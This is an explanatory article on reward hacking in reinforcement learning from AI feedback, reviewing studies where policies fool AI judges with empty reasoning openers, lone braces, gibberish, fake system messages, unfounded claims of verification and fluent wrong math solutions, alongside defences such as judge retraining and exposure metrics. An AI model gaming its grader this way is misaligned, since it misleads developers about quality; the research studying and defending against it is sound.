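# Mitigating reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

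## How a model's verdict becomes a reward, and how that reward is gamed

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the verdicts of another model. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. A second model grades those answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with high grades become more likely. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, and it replaces most or all of those people with a model. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2022 as part of a technique called Constitutional AI.

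An AI critic is any model whose verdict serves as the reward. Every AI critic makes mistakes, and a mistaken high grade reinforces the policy's behavior as strongly as a deserved one. Much of the research on RLAIF therefore studies what a policy does once it has found a mistake that raises its reward.

### Two forms of AI feedback

In the older form, a language model labels pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to reproduce the labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe this method in detail in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They showed a general-purpose model a text and two candidate responses, asked which was better, and turned the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" into a soft label, such as 0.6 and 0.4. Because language models tend to favour a candidate for its position, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a smaller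 model to score individual answers, so that 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, is close to the labelled probability that answer 1 is better. After that, the reward model supplies all the grades in training, and the labelling model is no longer used.

The newer form skips the reward model. Instead, a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade, scores each answer during training. Lee and colleagues had their judge rate answers from 1 to 10, weighted each rating by its probability, and rescaled the average to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge put 70% probability on 8 and 30% on 6, the answer would get 7.4 before rescaling. In mathematics, where a reference answer often exists, the judge more commonly compares the model's answer with the reference and returns yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

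A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before training began, and the policy's new answers resemble those less and less as it changes, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. A judge avoids this because it has no such training set, but it has to run on every answer the policy produces, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is large.

The first argument for AI feedback was cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, and they compared policies trained on each using Google's PaLM 2 models. On summarization, human raters preferred the RLAIF policy to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% for the RLHF policy. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a third task, raters found 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. Raters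 also preferred summaries from a policy trained on a judge's direct scores 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model distilled from a labeller of the same size. So AI labels could replace human ones, at least on these tasks and with models of that generation, but the win rates don't show what further training would have done. When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that several from the RLAIF policy ended with "How do I get over this?" although the original post had asked nothing similar. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality, so this may have been noise, but similar stock phrases also appear when a policy starts to exploit its grader's preferences.

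Developers today use AI critics more for lack of alternatives than to save money. A simple program can run unit tests or compare two integers, but it can't grade an essay. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that rules also work poorly on proofs and on mathematical answers that can be written in many equivalent forms. In these cases only an AI critic can read the answers at scale, so developers also have no easy way to catch its errors.

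### One prompt through a training step

Suppose the prompt is a hard mathematics problem and the reward comes from a judge that answers yes or no. The policy samples eight different answers. The judge accepts one and rejects seven, so one answer gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, determines how strongly to reinforce each answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each rejected answer gets about −0.38. The update raises the probability of every token in the accepted answer in proportion to its advantage and lowers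 the probability of the tokens in the rejected answers.

The fewer answers the judge accepts, the larger the advantage each accepted answer receives. If the judge had accepted six of the eight answers, each accepted one would have received only +0.58. If it had accepted all eight, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. A lone accepted answer on a hard prompt is therefore reinforced most strongly, whether or not the judge was right to accept it.

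GRPO simplifies an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, a 2017 OpenAI paper by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO compares each reward with the reward predicted by a second network, the value model, which is trained alongside the policy. It also clips the updates, so that once an action has become about 20% more or less likely than before the update, pushing it further in the favoured direction brings no more gain. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the value model, which for language models is usually about as large as the policy itself. In exchange, it needs many answers per prompt, and the DeepSeekMath team sampled 64.

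Both methods usually include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, in units called nats. For a single answer, the PPO version subtracts β · log(p_now / p_start) from the reward, where β sets the penalty's strength. If an answer has become ten times as likely as at the start, its reward falls by 2.3β. GRPO applies the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward, for the same purpose. Developers use the penalty mainly to keep the policy close to text the critic can grade reliably, but it penalizes real improvements as well as tricks.

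### Reward hacking and degenerate output

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting the AI critic's errors while the quality that the reward is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Definitions vary across the literature. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training that shifts probability towards answers with high reward and lower true quality, and cites a formal definition that requires quality to strictly decrease. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies the term more widely, to policies that exploit visible test cases or tamper with the environment where their code runs. With an AI critic, the weak point is the verdict itself. Counting flat quality as hacking makes sense there, because a score that rises while quality does not is no longer measuring quality.

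Degenerate output is text that has collapsed into a pattern of little use, such as repetition, boilerplate or an empty opening phrase. It is often a visible result of reward hacking, since some judges accept an opening phrase with no solution after it. But a policy can also hack its critic with proofs that are fluent and orderly but wrong, which are not degenerate. The training algorithm can also narrow a policy's output. Wang and colleagues describe how reinforcing the sampled answers lowers the probability of everything the policy did not sample, including reasonable alternatives, until its output becomes repetitive. A researcher who finds a policy repeating itself therefore still has to check whether the critic rewarded the repetition.

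### Why a test of accuracy misses the errors that matter

Before training, a developer would normally test the AI critic on a fixed set of answers with known labels. Suppose the set has 1,000 answers, and one of them follows a useless pattern that the critic always accepts. That error lowers the critic's measured accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose also that the policy writes 256 answers per training step, and one in a thousand follows the same pattern. The pattern then appears about once every four steps and earns a reward each time. On a hard prompt, an answer with the pattern may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Each reward makes the pattern a little more common, which brings more rewards. The critic's accuracy on the test set stays the same, even as the policy's answers become less like the ones in that set.

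Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge's accuracy on the static test predicted exploitation worse than chance in their runs (0.379, where chance is 0.5). This is because an error matters only if the policy samples it and the judge accepts it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and attributes hacking to growth in the bias term. Noise alone does limited harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyze the case where true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, and the score is their sum. Picking answers by score then favors some that scored well by chance, so only part of the apparent gain is real. That share equals Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),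 which is half when the variances are equal. True quality therefore keeps rising with the score, but more slowly.

Quality falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long replies when short ones would have been better.

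### Plotting the reward against a gold standard

The standard way to detect reward hacking is to compare the AI critic's reward with a gold standard, an independent measure of quality that the developer keeps out of the reward. The gold standard can be a known answer, human ratings, or a stronger judge. The developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals and plots both measures for each one.

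In the following invented series, the problems have known answers and the judge outputs yes or no. For simplicity, the judge accepts every correct answer.

| Checkpoint | Training reward (answers the judge accepts) | Accuracy (answers that are correct) | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 58% | 49% | 18% |
| 3 | 71% | 55% | 36% |
| 4 | 83% | 47% | 68% |
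| 5 | 94% | 21% | 92% |

A developer who saw only the reward would ship checkpoint 5, which gets about half as many problems right as the policy did at the start. A developer who also saw the accuracy column would choose checkpoint 3. The last column gives the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. This rate climbs from 3% to 92% because the wrong answers have changed, while the judge has stayed the same. The problem is visible well before accuracy starts to fall, since reward exceeds accuracy by 9 points at checkpoint 2 and by 16 at checkpoint 3.

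Gao and colleagues turned this kind of plot into a systematic experiment, and most later work on the problem borrows their design. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies using PPO and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, which they called overoptimization.

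The curves were regular enough to fit with two formulas. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The gold score then follows

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gain and β the strength of the later decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it on new data up to n = 60,000.

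Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped, though below roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat guessing. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL divergence from the initial policy, so it worked much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with open models and reproduced the rise and fall in the gold score. In those runs, a heavy enough KL penalty did stop the policy from overoptimizing a single reward model, but it significantly reduced performance.

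The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a developer can optimize with a given amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had not clearly answered. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. By that rule, ten times as much data allows about 2.3 more nats of safe movement, roughly the amount that best-of-n sampling adds when n increases tenfold.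 Labels from a model are cheap, but because of the logarithm, adding more of them extends the safe range slowly. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers, so the rule still needs to be tested under PPO or GRPO.

In all of these experiments, the gold standard is itself a model, so its verdicts can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their own work. They also suspected that reward models resemble one another too much for results from the synthetic setting to carry over safely to real ones. If the critic and the gold standard make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it will raise both curves, and the plot will show steady progress. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem, which is why so many experiments on AI critics use mathematics problems, even though these are the tasks that least need an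 AI judge.

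## Judges that accept empty answers

A judge can be fooled even when it has the correct answer and only needs to check whether another answer matches it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy they were training was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, about ten times larger. It read the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and returned YES or NO.

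During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting point rose sharply despite a small KL penalty. When the researchers tested the finished policy on 5,000 new questions, its whole answer was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases. Nearly all the other answers were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of the answers, so the run would have looked very successful from the reward alone.

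### The empty answers that judges accept

Zhao and colleagues followed up on the accident by collecting ten empty answers and submitting each one as the complete response to questions from five benchmarks, which ranged from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general reasoning. Some were bare symbols, such as a colon or a blank space. The rest were reasoning openers, phrases that introduce a solution without giving one.

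The judge from the collapsed run accepted these answers 66.8% of the time on average, and 90.9% of the time for the worst combination of answer and benchmark. Llama-3-70B averaged 80.6%. The proprietary models averaged 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, but each had at least one combination above 37%. A list of banned phrases would not have solved the problem, because other sentences with similar meanings also worked. When the researchers searched a large collection of text for sentences close in meaning to the known openers, GPT-4o accepted one of the new ones on half of the grade-school problems.

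Some newer judges have fewer of these flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested two open models released in 2026 on a wider set of patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected almost everything except a lone "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of problems.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept a colon as the answer to a mathematics problem because they sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's answer. The judge would then return YES whenever it can solve the problem, whatever the policy wrote. This would also explain why Qwen2.5 judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters made more of these errors than those with 7 and 14 billion.

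To test the idea, the researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the reference and the answer. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average error fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent. The result also depends on the rest of the prompt. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 12% of MATH problems, but when Lyu and colleagues used a different question-free template, the same model accepted it on 86% of their mathematics problems.

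Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was no more dependable. It lowered the larger judge's average error from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Retraining the judge on openers

Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on many openers labelled as wrong. They began with an existing dataset of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference, an answer and a YES or NO label. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it NO. In one such sentence, GPT-4o-mini wrote only that the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. None of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples and named the result Master-RM, for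 "reward model", although it is a judge that outputs YES or NO.

An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, was trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, so comparing the two judges isolates the effect of the added openers.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before retraining | 12.6% | 31.0% |
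| Multi-sub RM: Qwen2.5-7B retrained on ordinary answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM: Qwen2.5-7B retrained on ordinary answers and openers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training removed most of the errors, and the added openers removed most of the rest. The labels for the ordinary training came from Qwen2.5-72B. Although that model had failed as a judge, its verdicts on ordinary answers were good enough to train a far more robust one. The added openers also made the new judge less likely to accept bare symbols, even though none of the added examples was a bare symbol. On general reasoning questions, for example, acceptance of a blank answer fell from 11.5% to 0.1%.

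A judge can also get a low false-positive rate by rejecting too many answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated graders, describes a model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Master-RM doesn't seem to have this problem. On 500 ordinary answers, its agreement with human verdicts was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Multi-sub RM scored 0.91.

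These are all static tests, and Zhao and colleagues report no training run with Master-RM as the source of reward. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence by testing Master-RM on a much larger pool of short strings. Master-RM accepted at least one of them on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the benchmark, compared with close to zero for the original ten. When the strings followed a written-out wrong solution instead of replacing it, Master-RM accepted none.

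Li and colleagues also retrained a different judge, Qwen3-30B, and used it in reinforcement learning. With the original judge, the policy collapsed into giving answers that the judge wrongly accepted in 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on grade-school problems. None of the 20 runs with the retrained judge collapsed, and 19.0% of the policy's answers were correct, compared with 15.4% with the original judge. Retraining therefore improved the policy's answers as well as the judge's test results.

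The variety of the negative examples can matter a lot. The researchers tested a third judge, Omni-Judge, on strings from model families they had left out of its training. Its error rate was 30.4% before retraining and 32.3% after retraining on strings drawn at random from the pool. It fell to 10.0% when they balanced the training strings across nine kinds of pattern.

### A more accurate judge that fared worse

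Retraining a judge only for accuracy can backfire. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined a judge with a rule-based checker. The checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a correct one written in an unfamiliar form, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. The judge therefore rechecked every answer that the checker rejected.

The judge was a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own evaluations whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On a static test, its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Its recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

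They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against each version, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the gold standard. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward surged after about 450 iterations, and the score based on GPT-4o's verdicts later fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a lone "{" or long runs of random characters. In one case where the reference answer was 0.3, the judge's written reasoning treated the brace as a set containing 0.3 and equated that set with the number itself.

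With the original judge, the reward tracked the gold standard, and the best checkpoint averaged 57.3 points across six mathematics benchmarks. The best checkpoint with the fine-tuned judge averaged 55.6, barely above the 55.0 achieved with the rules alone. On a second training dataset, the fine-tuned judge clearly lowered the score, to 55.5 from 58.7 with the rules alone.

But the original judge was not robust. In static tests, it accepted bare symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time. The fine-tuned judge accepted more symbols (29.5%) and less gibberish (10.6%). Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws. The comparison is also confounded because only the fine-tuned judge saw the question, and Zhao and colleagues found that including the question can sharply raise the error rate.

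Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. xVerify-3B, another judge trained for the task, returns a verdict without writing out reasoning. It accepted only 0.4% of the test patterns on average, and when Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold standard.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Lyu and colleagues explain such differences by looking at how often the policy produces a pattern as well as how often the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get a quantity called exposure:

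exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of answers the policy generates per training step, p is the share of its answers that follow the pattern before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. The result is the expected number of rewarded answers per step.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. Pattern A appears in 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. Pattern B appears in only 0.5%, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Then A earns about 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step, and B earns about 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2. B is the worse flaw in the judge, but the policy will probably exploit A first.

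This was hard to test because the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced empty answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns under study. Thirteen of these patterns, including symbols, gibberish and bare claims that the answer is correct, came from Huang and colleagues. The other was the reasoning opener from Zhao and colleagues.

Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some of them replaced by the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how readily the judge accepted it.

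The researchers measured the false-positive rates of seven judges and recorded every exposure before training began. They did 36 main runs of 300 steps each, including three controls without seeding. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure (false-positive rate times production rate) in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2. In five runs, it had the highest value of neither rate.

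Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would set in, which was at about step 281 / exposure^1.03 across these runs. By that formula, pattern A in the example would take hold around step 88 and pattern B around step 233, if no other pattern took hold first. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

The false-positive rate works almost as well as exposure for a developer who only wants a list of dangerous patterns. Lyu and colleagues measured how well each score separates exploited from unexploited patterns, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate 0.937. Exposure's advantage is mainly in predicting which pattern comes first.

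Since seeding had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, the researchers ran six more tests that seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which the pattern with higher exposure scored lower on one of exposure's two factors, and the policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six tests. In one pair, which closely resembled the example above, about 2.1% of the time the policy claimed that advanced algorithms had confirmed its answer, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. About 0.5% of the time, the policy claimed that unnamed theorems proved its answer, and the judge accepted that claim 90% of the time. The claim about algorithms took hold first in both runs, at steps 60 and 50, somewhat earlier than the predicted steps of 82 and 81.

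The same method helps with the two judges from Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues trained identical starting policies against both. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, the only run in which the original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92. The original judge therefore also had exploitable flaws, but policies earned fewer rewards from them.

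### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues split their problems into a hard pool, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy pool, which it had solved five to seven times. All 12 runs with exploitation used the hard pool. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the pool, the hard-pool run showed exploitation in seven pairs and the easy-pool run in none. The judges were no stricter on easy problems, accepting 14.7% of the seeded patterns in both pools early in training.

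The difference comes from how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The advantage is about 2.5 with one accepted answer and 0.5 with six. The earlier figures of 2.65 and 0.58 are slightly higher because they use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by eight, while this formula divides it by seven. In the actual runs, an accepted exploit on a hard prompt had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy prompt.

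Rejected answers matter too, because they push the pattern's probability back down. Averaged over accepted and rejected answers, a pattern's advantage is roughly

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

The judges accepted around 22% of the starting policy's answers on hard prompts, where a pattern with a false-positive rate of 0.61 has an average advantage of +0.94. On easy prompts, the judges accepted about 64% of answers, and the same pattern averages −0.06 because attempting the problem earns more reward. Training therefore slowly suppresses the pattern there. A pattern with a rate of 0.90 still has a positive average advantage on easy prompts, but it is +0.54, compared with +1.64 on hard ones. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by the production rate, and the resulting score (0.993) separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (0.974).

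This makes hard prompts a trade-off for developers, since they also give correct answers their largest advantages. The experiment is limited because its two pools of problems differed in source as well as difficulty, and the researchers did not train on pools from a single source.

### Blocking one pattern by rule

A developer who has found an exploited pattern can add a rule that rejects it before the judge's verdict counts. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of the exploited runs, each with one pattern blocked throughout training, and exploitation occurred again in all four.

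In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, as a developer who had tested only the judge might do. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first. In the other two runs they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, and it switched to another one. The block delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Ranking patterns by exposure correctly identified the first one exploited in three of the four blocked runs, while ranking them by false-positive rate identified it in none. In the fourth run, the top-ranked pattern by exposure was a fake system message that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge was already accepting 26% of all the policy's answers, so the message had almost no advantage over an average answer, and the policy exploited the third-ranked pattern first instead.

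The policy can also switch from one exploit to another when nothing blocks the first. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate. In the earlier example, pattern A (0.61) starts out among answers that the judge accepts 22% of the time. Once A fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%, so A has little advantage left. The judge still accepts B (0.90) more often than average, so B can grow if the policy hasn't stopped producing it.

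This happened in one of the two runs that resembled the example. The policy adopted the claim about algorithms at step 50 and the claim about theorems at step 70, and by step 300 the claim about theorems had replaced the one about algorithms. In the other run, the claim about theorems had already disappeared from the policy's answers, so no replacement followed. Exposure at the start of training therefore predicts the first exploited pattern but not the last. A developer who blocks patterns one at a time would have to measure production rates again after each block, because training changes them.

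### Policies that were never taught the patterns

The main weakness of this evidence is the seeding. In the three control runs without it, no pattern took hold within 300 steps, even though the judge was the most vulnerable of the seven. Seeding shows that production rates matter, but not how a policy starts producing empty answers. Research on rubric judges instead plants biases in the judge.

Heavy seeding can also make collapse very fast. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56% of the answers the grader accepted were already exploits when reinforcement learning began. After GRPO on just 320 sampled answers, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

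The policies that collapsed in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues found such answers without seeding. Policy size may matter, since the first two groups used a policy with 7 billion parameters and Lyu and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion. Batch size may matter too. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per iteration, 32 times as many as the 256 in the seeded runs, so a rare pattern had far more chances to appear and earn a reward.

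Large batches also make the audit harder. A pattern absent from a sample of 4,000 answers may still occur in up to about 0.075% of the policy's answers, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would appear about six times in every iteration of 8,192 answers. A developer training at that scale would need a much larger sample to rule out a pattern that rare.

The exposure experiments cover one policy trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They cover only patterns that the researchers already knew about and could detect with simple rules. Those rules would not catch a fluent wrong proof, and larger policies may find other answers that the rules would miss.

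## Larger judges and fluent wrong answers in mathematics

A policy can also fool its judge with a solution that looks ordinary but is wrong. A judge without a reference answer is especially vulnerable because it has to find the mistake on its own. One defence is to use a larger judge, which should be better at finding mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested how much this helps by training small policies on school mathematics against judges of several sizes.

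### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

The two policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first fine-tuned both on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The smaller policy then solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one 61%. The judges were eight off-the-shelf models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang paired the smaller policy with seven of them and the larger policy with five, and ran each of the 12 pairings with two to four random seeds. In all but one pairing, the judge was at least as large as the policy.

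The judges stayed frozen during training. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, with a prompt to answer Yes or No on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the log ratio of the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", rescaled to between 0 and 1. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty and ran for 150 to 250 steps, each with eight problems and eight answers per problem.

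To count accepted answers, Wang set a threshold for each pairing before training, at the score that let through 80% of correct answers. Some judges accepted many more wrong answers than others from the start, so Wang measured the increase relative to the room that was left:

newly accepted share = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training, and FPR is its current rate. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, the newly accepted share is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

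### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

The judges accepted more of the policies' held-out answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang logged acceptance, but accuracy showed no clear improvement. Averaged over seeds, the largest accuracy gain for any pairing at any checkpoint was 0.037, about one standard error for a test of 200 problems. Small improvements remain possible, since single runs gained up to 0.085. Accuracy fell sharply against weak judges, with the smaller policy dropping from 33% to 9% against the Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters and to 2% against an OLMo judge with 1 billion.

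A developer monitoring accuracy on the training problems would have seen it rise in 11 of the 12 pairings. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the larger policy's training accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. But training answers are random samples from the policy, while the held-out test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. After 50 steps of this pairing, accuracy on the held-out problems had risen by 23 points with random sampling but by only 3.5 points with greedy decoding (95% interval −2.4 to 9.4). Training had mostly made the policy give answers it already favored more consistently. Wang found the same pattern in all four rising pairings he checked.

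Flat accuracy could also mean that the training was too short to teach the policies anything. As a control, Wang repeated the training with rewards from the true labels and tested the resulting policies on 500 problems. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (0.013 to 0.096), so the training could improve it, which suggests that the judges' rewards were the reason it didn't improve in the main runs. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), which is not a detectable gain, so its failure to improve in the main runs is not evidence against the judges. Its collapses are evidence against them, because with true labels it still solved 32% of the 200 problems after 150 steps, so the fall to 9% came from the judge's rewards.

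The evidence is weaker for the larger policy with the strongest judge. On the 200 problems, that policy finished at 61% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and at 65% with true labels, a difference not much bigger than the standard error of either figure. The control also had only two seeds per policy.

### Wrong answers that read like honest solutions

One GSM8K problem asks how many pictures three children drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. After 57 training steps against the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The judge scored this solution 0.82 and accepted it. The solution contains no stock phrase or stray symbol that a rule could catch, and a person skimming it could easily miss the error.

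The policies made mistakes like this before reinforcement learning too, so one such answer doesn't prove hacking. The evidence for hacking is that training made judges accept far more of these mistakes. On another problem, where the correct answer is 12,000, the smaller policy answered 7,000 and 14,500 in two samples before training, and the 3-billion-parameter judge scored them 0.15 and 0.32. After 22 steps, the policy answered 1,550, and the judge scored it 0.68.

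GRPO can reward a fluent wrong answer even when every answer in the group is wrong, because it only compares the answers with one another. If seven wrong answers score 0.15 and the eighth scores 0.32, the eighth gets the same advantage as it would if it were the only one accepted under a yes-or-no reward.

Wang sampled 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, and an AI model sorted them by their first error. In 127 the plan was wrong, for example because it missed a step. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread the problem. Most of the remaining 11 were correct or disputable. Accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than rejected ones in all 11 pairings sampled, so the policies were not getting wrong answers accepted by making them longer. The AI model also ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction. Wang read all the sampled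 answers himself.

A judge that has the reference answer can easily reject a plausible wrong number, which may push a policy towards cruder tricks. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the true answers to GSM8K problems, and the policy hacked it with extra brackets and HTML tags.

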